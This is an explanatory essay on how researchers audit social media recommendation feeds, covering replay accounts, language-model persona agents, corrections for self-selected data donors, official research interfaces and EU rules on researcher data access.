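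The desktop records also leave out phone viewing, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who watches political videos at a desk and music videos on the bus has a more varied history than those records show.

Publicity for the study left out most of these qualifications. The titles of the press release and of a Reason magazine article, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024), both refer to "people" in general. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of the study whom Brown quotes, was more careful, saying that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they typically do. Even if that is true on average, the recommender could still lead some individuals to more radical content than they would otherwise have watched.

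### What a replayed history leaves out

Nielsen's records are web addresses, which let the researchers identify each video and how long the person stayed on it. The replay accounts played the same videos for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, and halved the pauses between videos. The paper does not describe them repeating anyone's searches or likes.

These omissions could favour the study's conclusion. If a far-right enthusiast also likes videos, searches for favourite speakers and has watched them for years, YouTube has much stronger evidence of that interest than it would get from 60 half-watched videos. The enthusiast's real recommendations may therefore have been more partisan than those the replay accounts got. The subtraction would then make the recommender look more moderating than it was for that person.

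Subscriptions are the best-tested of the missing signals. After two anonymous reviewers asked for more checks, the researchers reran the experiment for the 17 heaviest far-right histories, with each account subscribed to the three channels it had visited most. The results were very similar, which is reassuring because subscribers accounted for most views of extremist channels in Chen and colleagues' study. The reviewers also prompted the far-left experiment and a check that scored channels by how anti-establishment they were. That check gave similar results too. The journal doesn't seem to have published a letter disputing the study, so these checks are the closest thing to a public exchange of criticism and reply.

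The baselines of 0.016 to 0.047 suggest that the clicking rules also affect the result. Real viewers don't open the top recommendation every time, and even those who rely on recommendations pick the ones that appeal to them. The rule-following accounts are therefore useful for comparison but poor models of real viewers.

For some questions, the lack of searches is an advantage. An auditor with a donor's full record could isolate the effect of searching by having two accounts replay the same videos and only one repeat the donor's searches.

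### Language models with survey profiles

Replay accounts can't react to anything the recorded person didn't see, so once the feed offers new videos, researchers need a rule for choosing among them. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* points out that scripted rules often produce very artificial behaviour. Several teams have therefore tried having a language model decide what a given person would do.

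Morosini and colleagues built test accounts on X from 14 personas. They took each persona's age, gender, race, education and location from US census data, and its political outlook from a Pew Research Center typology. One persona was a white woman under 30 in Massachusetts who had finished high school and belonged to a group Pew calls the "Outsider Left". GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, received the persona's description with each post and chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

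According to the paper's abstract, the researchers deployed 1,120 accounts, 80 for each persona. According to its appendix, many failed X's verification and only 826 ran, for an average of 13 days each, in the weeks after the November 2024 election. They browsed both the For You feed and the Following feed, which lists posts from followed accounts chronologically. The table shows each kind of post's share of the Following feed and how much larger or smaller that share was in For You.

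| Kind of post | Share of Following | Change in For You, all personas | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14% | +18% | +9% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% (not significant) | −1% (not significant) | −17% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +80% | −4% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32% | +37% | +26% |

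These are relative changes, so toxic posts went from 3.9% of what the accounts saw to about 5.4%. The baseline also depends on whom the accounts followed. GPT-4o chose whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts, so X's recommendations influenced both sides of the comparison. A real user who follows colleagues and a football club would have a different Following feed, and the percentages would differ too.

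The 14 personas are a small sample of Americans and may not be representative. Four belong to the Outsider Left, which makes up 10% of the public. None belongs to the "Stressed Sideliners", who pay little attention to politics and make up 15% of adults. The age weights are based on 84% of people under 30 and 45% of those over 65 using Twitter, but these figures look more like rates of social media use in general.

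The design was mainly meant to test whether X treats users differently because of their age, gender or location. About a quarter of each persona's accounts kept the persona's original details. The rest had a different birth date, a name suggesting another gender, or an IP address in another place, while the instructions given to GPT-4o stayed the same.

Averaged over all personas, these changes had little effect. Two of the 18 estimates were significant at the 5% level, and neither survived a correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. Joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the changes had no effect on any persona. Morosini and colleagues conclude that X responds to these details, but in different directions for different kinds of user. They call this part of the analysis exploratory.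 With only about 15 accounts in each group, such tests can produce too many false positives.

The study didn't compare the agents' behaviour with that of real users, and some of what the agents did looks unusual. They opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6% and followed only 13 authors in 243,259 decisions. Morosini and colleagues argue that their method needs only behaviour that is the same across copies of a persona and realistic enough to trigger personalisation. That is a reasonable defence of the comparison between ages, but a weaker defence of the figures in the table. They acknowledge that the model's habits may have affected the mix of post types in the feed.

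### Fitting a model to two real people

*PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the people they were meant to imitate. The researchers recorded two people browsing short videos, 1,719 in total, and had an automated interviewer ask each of them about their tastes. They then trained a language model that can process both images and text to predict how long each person would watch a video. They used the first 80% of the recordings for training and the last 10% for testing.

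| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Average watch time in the recordings | 7.8 seconds | 21.9 seconds |
| Average error before training | 6.7 seconds | 19.1 seconds |
| Average error after training | 5.1 seconds | 19.1 seconds |
| Relative error before training | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Relative error after training | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The relative error divides each mistake by the average of the real and predicted times, so it ranges from 0 to 2. It fell a good deal for both people after training. Measured in seconds, however, the predictions for B did not improve, and were off by nearly as much as B's average watch time.

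Even A's error of 5.1 seconds may be little better than a simple guess. If A's watch times followed an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare, always guessing the median would be off by about 5.4 seconds on average. The paper doesn't report the error for such a guess.

Removing the persona description raised A's relative error only from 0.617 to 0.633, while removing the training on recorded behaviour raised it to 1.161. Most of the realism therefore came from that training. If the same is true on X, a survey profile alone may not make a language model behave much like the person it describes.

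Zhao, Yang and colleagues used the trained agents to audit three Chinese video platforms. Over 800 videos on new Bilibili accounts, the number of different categories in each run of 50 videos fell by 20% for A's agent and 40% for B's. The audit had no comparison account that watched every video for the same length of time, so it isn't clear how much of this narrowing was a response to the agents' tastes.

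The researchers also measured how easily a user could escape an established feed. Each agent behaved normally for 400 videos and then reversed its watch times for another 400. A video the person would have watched for longer than 90% of others now got a watch time from the bottom 10%. They compared the mix of categories in the two phases using a score that is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no categories in common.

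Bilibili scored highest, at 0.34 for A and 0.27 for B. Kuaishou scored 0.27 and 0.24, and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, scored 0.29 and 0.11. The researchers conclude that Bilibili is the easiest of the three to escape. But any two batches of 400 videos differ somewhat, and the experiment did not include an agent that kept the same behaviour throughout. The ranking is also based on only two people and could easily change.

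*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) puts simulated users to a harder test by comparing them with the results of real experiments on food recommendations and with what people did while shopping online. An auditor could run a similar test for feeds by building an agent from the first half of a donor's record and checking whether it ends up with a feed like the one the donor got in the second half.

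### When the simulated user changes too

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, May 2026) describes a problem that could remain even if simulated users behaved like real people on average. A short description leaves most of a person's traits open, and a language model fills them in from whatever it reads next. In the paper's example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. The model may play a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. An experiment meant to compare the two coaches would then also be comparing two different men.

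Suppose athletes rate any coach 4 out of 5, and everyone else rates any coach 3. If 80% of the simulated users become athletes with the first coach and 30% with the second, the average ratings will be 3.8 and 3.3. The first coach looks better by half a point although the two are equally good. In general,

observed effect = true effect + effect of the change in the users

The second term can be positive or negative. Lin and colleagues tested for it by asking simulated users about traits that the experiment could not change in a real person, such as race. In one experiment, the users read a statement for or against making border security a priority. In others, they discussed a book or film with an assistant that was biased for or against it. The researchers used six models, usually with 100 simulated people and 30 repetitions for each.

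The answers about fixed traits often differed between the two versions of an experiment, by amounts that varied widely across models. Chance alone would produce an average difference of about 10 percentage points if each version had 30 answers to an evenly split yes-or-no question. But the estimated effects also shifted as the researchers added more details to the descriptions, which suggests that the changes in the users affected the results.

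Adding details reduced the problem for many models, especially when the details related to the subject of the experiment. General facts such as income and region sometimes made it worse. Two of the smaller, older models showed very little change in the film experiment. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more prone to the problem because they are better at inferring a whole person from a few clues. If so, replacing GPT-4o with a newer model would not necessarily make an audit safer.

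The same reasoning applies to an audit that changes a trait in the model's instructions. If the age in the instructions changes from 25 to 55, the model may also play someone richer, more religious and more conservative. The feed would respond to all of these traits, and the auditor would attribute the whole difference to age.

Morosini and colleagues' comparison within each persona largely avoids this. They changed the birth date given to X but not the age in GPT-4o's instructions, so the model had no information about the change. It also judged each post with no memory of earlier ones, so a long run of similar posts could not gradually change how it played the persona.

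Individual posts could still affect which traits GPT-4o assumed. If X sent more hunting posts to the accounts with the older birth date, GPT-4o might respond to each as a hunter would, leading X to send more. But GPT-4o would react to the same post in the same way on the copies with the younger birth date, so the difference would still have started with X's response to the birth date. The comparison is therefore a fair test of how X treats two accounts that GPT-4o controls, though not necessarily of how it treats two real people.

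The comparison between left-leaning and right-leaning personas has no such protection, because their instructions differ. Toxic posts were 80% more common in For You than in Following for the left-leaning personas, and no more common for the right-leaning ones. This difference could reflect how X treats the two groups. Alternatively, GPT-4o may tend, when playing a progressive, to open the replies under hostile posts that many real progressives might scroll past, and X may count this as interest.

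PersonaAct calculated its reversed watch times without giving the model a new description, so they avoid Lin and colleagues' objection. They are unrealistic, though, because a real person's tastes don't reverse overnight. Replay accounts also avoid the objection, at least while they follow the recorded history, because they don't use a language model.

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) argues that researchers should check simulated populations systematically before relying on them. Lin and colleagues' test would be easy to add to an audit like the one on X. After a sample of posts, the auditor could ask the model about traits its instructions don't specify, such as religion or number of children. If the answers changed between posts, the account would not be behaving like a single person, even if its age, gender and politics matched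 a survey exactly.

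## Correcting opt-in samples with weights and outside benchmarks

An auditor with a lopsided sample can sometimes repair the figure afterwards. On the made-up platform, the topic fills 20% of searchers' feeds and 1% of everyone else's. Searchers are 10% of users but 25% of the keen volunteers, so the audit reports 5.75% instead of the true 2.9%. Weighting gives each group its share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

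searchers: 10% / 25% = 0.4

others: 90% / 75% = 1.2

The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.4 × 20% + 0.75 × 1.2 × 1% = 2.9%. The method also works for the shy volunteers, only about 5% of whom are searchers, with weights of 1.9 for searchers and 0.95 for everyone else. But a sample of 25 shy volunteers would contain no searchers about a quarter of the time, and an auditor can't increase the weight of a group that is missing from the sample.

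### Weighting by the wrong trait

Auditors rarely know what share of users have searched for a topic, so they usually weight by traits that a census records, such as age. Suppose searching is equally common at all ages, and young people are over-represented among the volunteers. Weighting by age corrects the sample's age profile, but searchers are still 25% of the volunteers in every age group, so the estimate stays at 5.75%.

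Even weighting on a trait that predicts searching may help very little. Suppose half the users are under 30, and 15% of them have searched for the topic, compared with 5% of older users. If searchers of any age are three times as likely to join as non-searchers, they make up about 35% of the younger volunteers and 14% of the older ones. Weighting each age group to half the sample lowers the estimate only from 5.75% to 5.6%, because searchers are over-represented within both groups. A sample weighted to match the census on age, gender and region can therefore be almost as far off as the unweighted sample.

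### Reporting a range

The auditor could get the share of searchers from a survey of randomly chosen users, but people forget searches or prefer not to mention them. If the auditor knows only that the share lies between 5% and 20%, the average lies between

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%

and

0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 1% = 4.8%

This range is wide, but it is still informative because it rules out the unweighted 5.75%.

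It also assumes that searchers who joined have the same feeds, on average, as searchers who didn't. If the true average for searchers could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the range widens to 1.45–6.8%. The volunteers are only 1.2% of users, so without assumptions about the feeds of the other 98.8%, the platform average could be anywhere from 0.07% to 98.9%.

### Modelling who takes part

Inverse probability weighting can adjust for many traits at once. Researchers need some information about everyone they invited, such as answers to a survey that came before the request for data. They use it to estimate each person's chance of donating, p(x), from known traits x, and give each donor a weight of 1/p(x):

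estimate = Σ Y/p(x) / Σ 1/p(x)

Both sums run over the donors. Of the made-up platform's 100,000 users, 10,000 are searchers. Each searcher has a 3% chance of joining, so 300 join and each represents about 33 people. Everyone else has a 1% chance, so 900 join and each represents 100 people. The weighted totals are therefore 10,000 searchers and 90,000 others, the same as on the platform.

The method assumes that everyone has some chance of joining. This fails when a study uses a desktop extension, because people who watch only on phones can't take part. It also assumes that, among people with the same known traits, joining doesn't depend on the feed. When searchers with alarming feeds were the most eager to join, weighting by search left the estimate at 3.6%.

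The Type II Tobit model, also known as the Heckman selection model, tries to deal with that second problem. It has one equation for joining and one for the feed:

willingness = a + bz + u

Y = c + dx + e

A person joins if their willingness is above zero, and researchers see Y only for those who join. The term u covers everything else that makes someone willing, and e covers everything else that affects their feed. If u and e have a correlation r, the expected result for someone who joins is

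c + dx + r × σ × λ

where σ is the standard deviation of e. The factor λ depends on the person's predicted chance of joining, and rises as that chance falls. At 1.2% it is about 2.6, so with a σ of 5.7 points, a correlation of only 0.19 would be enough to produce the example's error of 2.85 points. The model estimates the last term and removes it.

The correction assumes that u and e jointly follow a normal distribution. This describes many feeds poorly, because most people see almost none of a topic and a few see a great deal. Researchers also need a variable in z that affects whether people join but not their feeds. Without one, the correction depends almost entirely on the normality assumption.

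Offering a bonus to a random half of the people invited would serve this purpose. Suppose 1% of those not offered the bonus join, and the topic makes up 6% of their feeds on average, while 2% of those offered it join, with an average of 5%. If the bonus deters nobody, the extra people it brought in must average 4%. This would be evidence that the people most willing to join have more of the topic in their feeds. Estimating what the remaining 98% see would still require extrapolating a long way.

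In the workshop slides *Digital Traces via Data Donations*, Hase (2026) sums up the attempts so far to correct for who takes part as "limited studies, limited success". Hase points researchers to a 2022 paper by Pak, Cotter and Thorson, who applied both methods to records of people's past online activity. Using both is a sensible check because they make different assumptions. But if the results differ, the donated records alone can't show which is closer to the truth, and even matching results may both be wrong.

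### Trying to recruit a better sample

Researchers can also try to reduce the bias before they collect the data. Hase and Haim (2024), in *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, tested three ways to do this: offering technical support during the donation, offering personalised incentives, and stressing the value of the data to society. They ran two preregistered experiments, one with 345 students and one with 2,039 members of an online panel. None of the three methods effectively reduced the number of people who dropped out or the differences between those who donated and those who didn't.

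Both were convenience samples, so the measures might work better on people who rarely take part in research. But the result on social value agrees with Keusch and colleagues' experiment on wording. Berke and colleagues found that small bonuses raised the sharing rate, but this reduces bias only if the bonuses appeal more to the kinds of people who were missing, which an auditor can't assume.

Hase also recommends asking for data donations within randomly recruited panels. Panel members can still refuse, but researchers will have the information about them that the weighting methods need.

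### One noisy answer from people who refuse

None of these corrections uses any data from the feeds of people who refused. Chen, Hartmann and West (2022), in *Differentially Private Propensity Scores for Bias Correction*, propose a way to get a very small amount of it. Their method, DiPPS, relies on people who won't hand over their data but will let their own device answer one question about it, with random noise to protect them. It works as follows:

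1. The researchers train a model on the participants' data that sorts records into groups. It gives each record a probability of belonging to each group.
2. They send the model to the non-participants' devices. Each device applies it to its owner's data, which never leave the device.
3. The device draws one group at random and reports it. A group's chance of being drawn is proportional to exp(ε × q / 2), where q is the model's probability for that group, so the best match is the likeliest answer but not a certain one.
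4. The researchers count the reports, correct for the noise and estimate what share of non-participants belongs to each group.
5. They calculate the proportion of each group that participated, and weight the participants by its inverse.

The number ε sets the level of privacy. No report may be more than e^ε times as likely to come from one person's data as from another's, so a lower ε protects people better. A typical choice is 1.

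Suppose an auditor on the made-up platform used just two groups, searchers and others. With ε = 1, a searcher's device would report "searcher" 62.2% of the time, and anyone else's would do so 37.8% of the time. A single report therefore reveals little about its sender. If 40.2% of all reports were "searcher", the auditor could find the true share s by solving

0.622 × s + 0.378 × (1 − s) = 0.402

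which gives 9.8%, the correct figure for people who did not join.

This privacy protection requires a much larger sample. With 1,000 reports, the 95% margin of error on that 9.8% would be about 12 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 points would take around 40,000 reports. The paper uses a different correction, which approximates the shares from the logarithms of the counts. It gives about 10% in this example, but at ε = 10 it would give about 28%, so weaker privacy does not guarantee a better estimate. In the paper's experiments, the error also did not always fall as ε rose.

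DiPPS has an advantage over ordinary weighting because its groups can describe the feed itself. An auditor could group people by whether the topic makes up 1%, 10% or 30% of what they see. If people in the 30% group were the most eager to join, the auditor could detect that from the refusers' reports and correct for it. But the model learns its groups from the participants, so it has no group for a kind of feed that none of them had.

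Chen, Hartmann and West tested DiPPS on four public datasets, none of them from a recommender feed. They used one variable in each dataset to divide it into "participants" and "non-participants", then tried to estimate the non-participants' averages. The table shows the average error with ε = 1 and every variable scaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Data | Participants | Non-participants | No correction | DiPPS | Same method without noise |
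|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to a news site | Used its bulletin boards | Did not | 0.150 | 0.087 | 0.066 |
| Credit cards | Did not default | Defaulted | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| Food purchases | Received food assistance | Did not | 0.360 | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| Beijing weather, first pair of sites | City | Countryside | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.046 |

DiPPS reduced the error in all four by 14% to 73%. It made some other estimates worse. In the credit card data, for example, the error in the medians rose from 0.016 to 0.046. The researchers describe the improvement as often only moderate.

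Every "non-participant" in these tests also supplied an answer, which real refusers may not do. The method can't correct for people who won't share even one noisy answer, as the paper acknowledges. A platform could reach most of the other refusers by building the method into its app. An outside auditor would have to persuade people who had just refused to donate their data to download it anyway and run a program on it. Many would probably not complete these steps, since more than half of the people who were willing to donate in Keusch and colleagues' study never delivered a usable file.

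### Random samples of videos

Auditors can also check their results against data that no volunteer or test account selected. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools that publish statistics from random samples of all the videos on YouTube and TikTok.

The researchers get the samples by guessing video addresses. A YouTube address ends in an 11-character code. YouTube's search engine ignores capitalisation and indexes a code that contains a hyphen by the part before it, so a search for a short random string can find real videos. On TikTok, the first half of a video's code, in binary, records the second the video was posted, so the researchers pick a random second and try tens of thousands of possible endings.

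With these samples, an auditor who finds 5,000 videos on a topic can estimate what fraction of the platform's videos they represent. The samples also show how unusual popular videos are, since a YouTube video with just 150 views ranks above about two thirds of the others.

For the same reason, they are a poor guide to what feeds contain. If only one of 100 videos is about betting, and it has a million views while the others have 100 each, betting makes up 1% of the supply and 99% of the viewing. Zheng and colleagues say that studies of exposure need other kinds of samples, and offer theirs as context.

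That context could help explain some results from test accounts. Pecher and colleagues, for example, could not tell whether their TikTok accounts got few vaccine videos because few new ones were available. The TikTok method can sample particular dates, so researchers could use it to estimate the supply of new vaccine videos in September 2025, but they would need a large sample. If one new video in 10,000 were about vaccines, 100,000 random videos would include only about ten.

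### What the official research interfaces miss

TikTok and Meta also let approved researchers search public posts through official interfaces. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* tested how complete these interfaces are by trying to retrieve posts that two test accounts had received, one on TikTok before the 2025 German election and one on Instagram before the 2024 American election. About 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts were available. For the available posts, TikTok's interface supplied 17% of the data fields that the platform sends to a user's browser, and Meta's supplied 42%. The missing fields included ones that seem to record warnings or reduced distribution.

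The Instagram figure is partly out of date. For much of the study period, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, a rule that excluded 49% of the posts the test account saw. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. At 100, the rule would have excluded only 2.5% of the same posts, although other restrictions still apply. Both coverage rates come from a single account that interacted mainly with political posts, so they may not hold for other feeds.

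By 4 March 2025, a week after the recording ended, 23% of the TikTok posts were no longer online. Of the political posts, 54% remained, compared with 79% of the others. By these figures, political posts made up about 10% of what the account had received but 7% of what researchers could still find. An auditor who reconstructed feeds from the interface would therefore understate the amount of political content, and probably of other material that TikTok or its users tend to remove.

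Samples from the interface can also be skewed toward particular days. According to an earlier audit that Zheng and colleagues cite, more than 55% of the videos that TikTok's interface returned as "random" had been posted on a Saturday.

Complete coverage still wouldn't show who received each post. Researchers could add up view counts to approximate a per-impression average, though TikTok's counts can be up to ten days old. They could not calculate a per-user average or identify the users who account for most of a topic's views.

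### Access under European law

The interfaces exist partly because Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data for research on systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to elections. The Act doesn't define "publicly accessible", so platforms have some room to decide what to include. They have also rejected applications by interpreting "research on systemic risks" narrowly.

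The Commission has begun to enforce this duty. Its €120 million fine against X covered the company's failure to give researchers enough access. It has also preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta breach Article 40(12) by imposing burdensome procedures and providing incomplete data. The law firm Slaughter and May dates the TikTok finding to October 2025.

Article 40(4) matters more for the problem of selection. It allows researchers vetted by a national regulator to request non-public data, under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025. A team could in principle ask TikTok to draw a random sample of European accounts and report how much content on a topic each one received. That would remove the need for volunteers, and TikTok would know every account's chance of selection. None of the audits described here used data obtained this way, and the law would not help anyone studying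 American feeds.

Meanwhile, data donation could become harder. Hase warns that an amendment to EU data protection law would make it unfeasible.

### The Commission's findings on TikTok

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, a notice of 6 November 2026, contains no figures on ordinary users, although regulators can demand internal data that researchers rarely see. The Commission says that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, and that this can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. It preliminarily found that TikTok did not properly assess this "rabbit hole" effect or do enough to reduce it. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

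Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials told journalists they had obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. The officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them. Outsiders therefore don't know how the investigators chose the videos or what kinds of accounts had received them. At 200 videos a day, roughly what Zannettou and colleagues' donors watched, 20,000 videos would be 100 days of one person's viewing. That is plenty for studying how a feed responds to certain behaviour, but it can't establish how many people have such a feed.

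The Commission may not need that number, because its legal case is about whether TikTok assessed and reduced a risk, particularly to vulnerable people. But campaigners who cite the findings as proof of what most users see would go beyond the published evidence.

The claims about user controls also depend on how users behave. Officials said that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while, but it worked well in Kaplan and colleagues' cooking test, where accounts pressed it on every cooking video. Both findings could be right if real users press the button occasionally but keep watching, because, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of such requests.

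TikTok's own risk assessment does not fill the gap. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds little in the company's 2025 report about how often TikTok recommends similar videos in succession. TikTok rated the remaining risk as "medium", partly based on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Isola points out that removals are irrelevant to a risk that comes from repeated videos that break no rule.

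TikTok probably has much better evidence. Martin describes an internal review showing that the company had a control group of about 10% of users who did not get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose those users at random, comparing their feeds with everyone else's would show how common such exposure was and how much the changes reduced it.

### What an audit report should disclose

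Until researchers get data like that, readers have to judge selection from what auditors publish about their own methods. Boeschoten and colleagues include a quality checklist for donation studies in their framework. For audits of feeds, the following details matter most:

| What to report | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| The target quantity: which feed, country, dates and users, and whether the average is per user or per impression | Whether the figure answers the question in the headline |
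| The full recruitment text, where it appeared and any reward | Who had a reason to respond |
| The number of people invited, willing, successful and still taking part at the end, with any deletions | Where the sample could have become lopsided |
| The traits used for weighting, the source of the population shares, and the result before and after | Whether the weights could have corrected the bias that matters |
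| Volunteers' earlier searches, or a statement that the study did not collect them | Whether the user or the recommender brought up the topic first |
| Every seed video and search phrase, and how the test accounts responded to each kind of video | Which real users, if any, the accounts resemble |
| The age of each account, how much it had watched before recording began, and whether it used the app or the website | Whether the feed reflects a new account's defaults or a long history |
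| The number of accounts started, including any that failed or that the auditor left out | Whether a striking result is the most extreme of many |

Auditors who use an open call can at least report how often an advertisement ran or how many people visited the sign-up page. They can also publish the recruitment text without risking anyone's privacy.

A platform could use published details to recognise test accounts, which is the problem the European officials mentioned. An auditor can withhold the details while the accounts are running and release them with the results. If the auditor needs the same accounts for a later round, an independent reviewer could check the seeds and searches in confidence.
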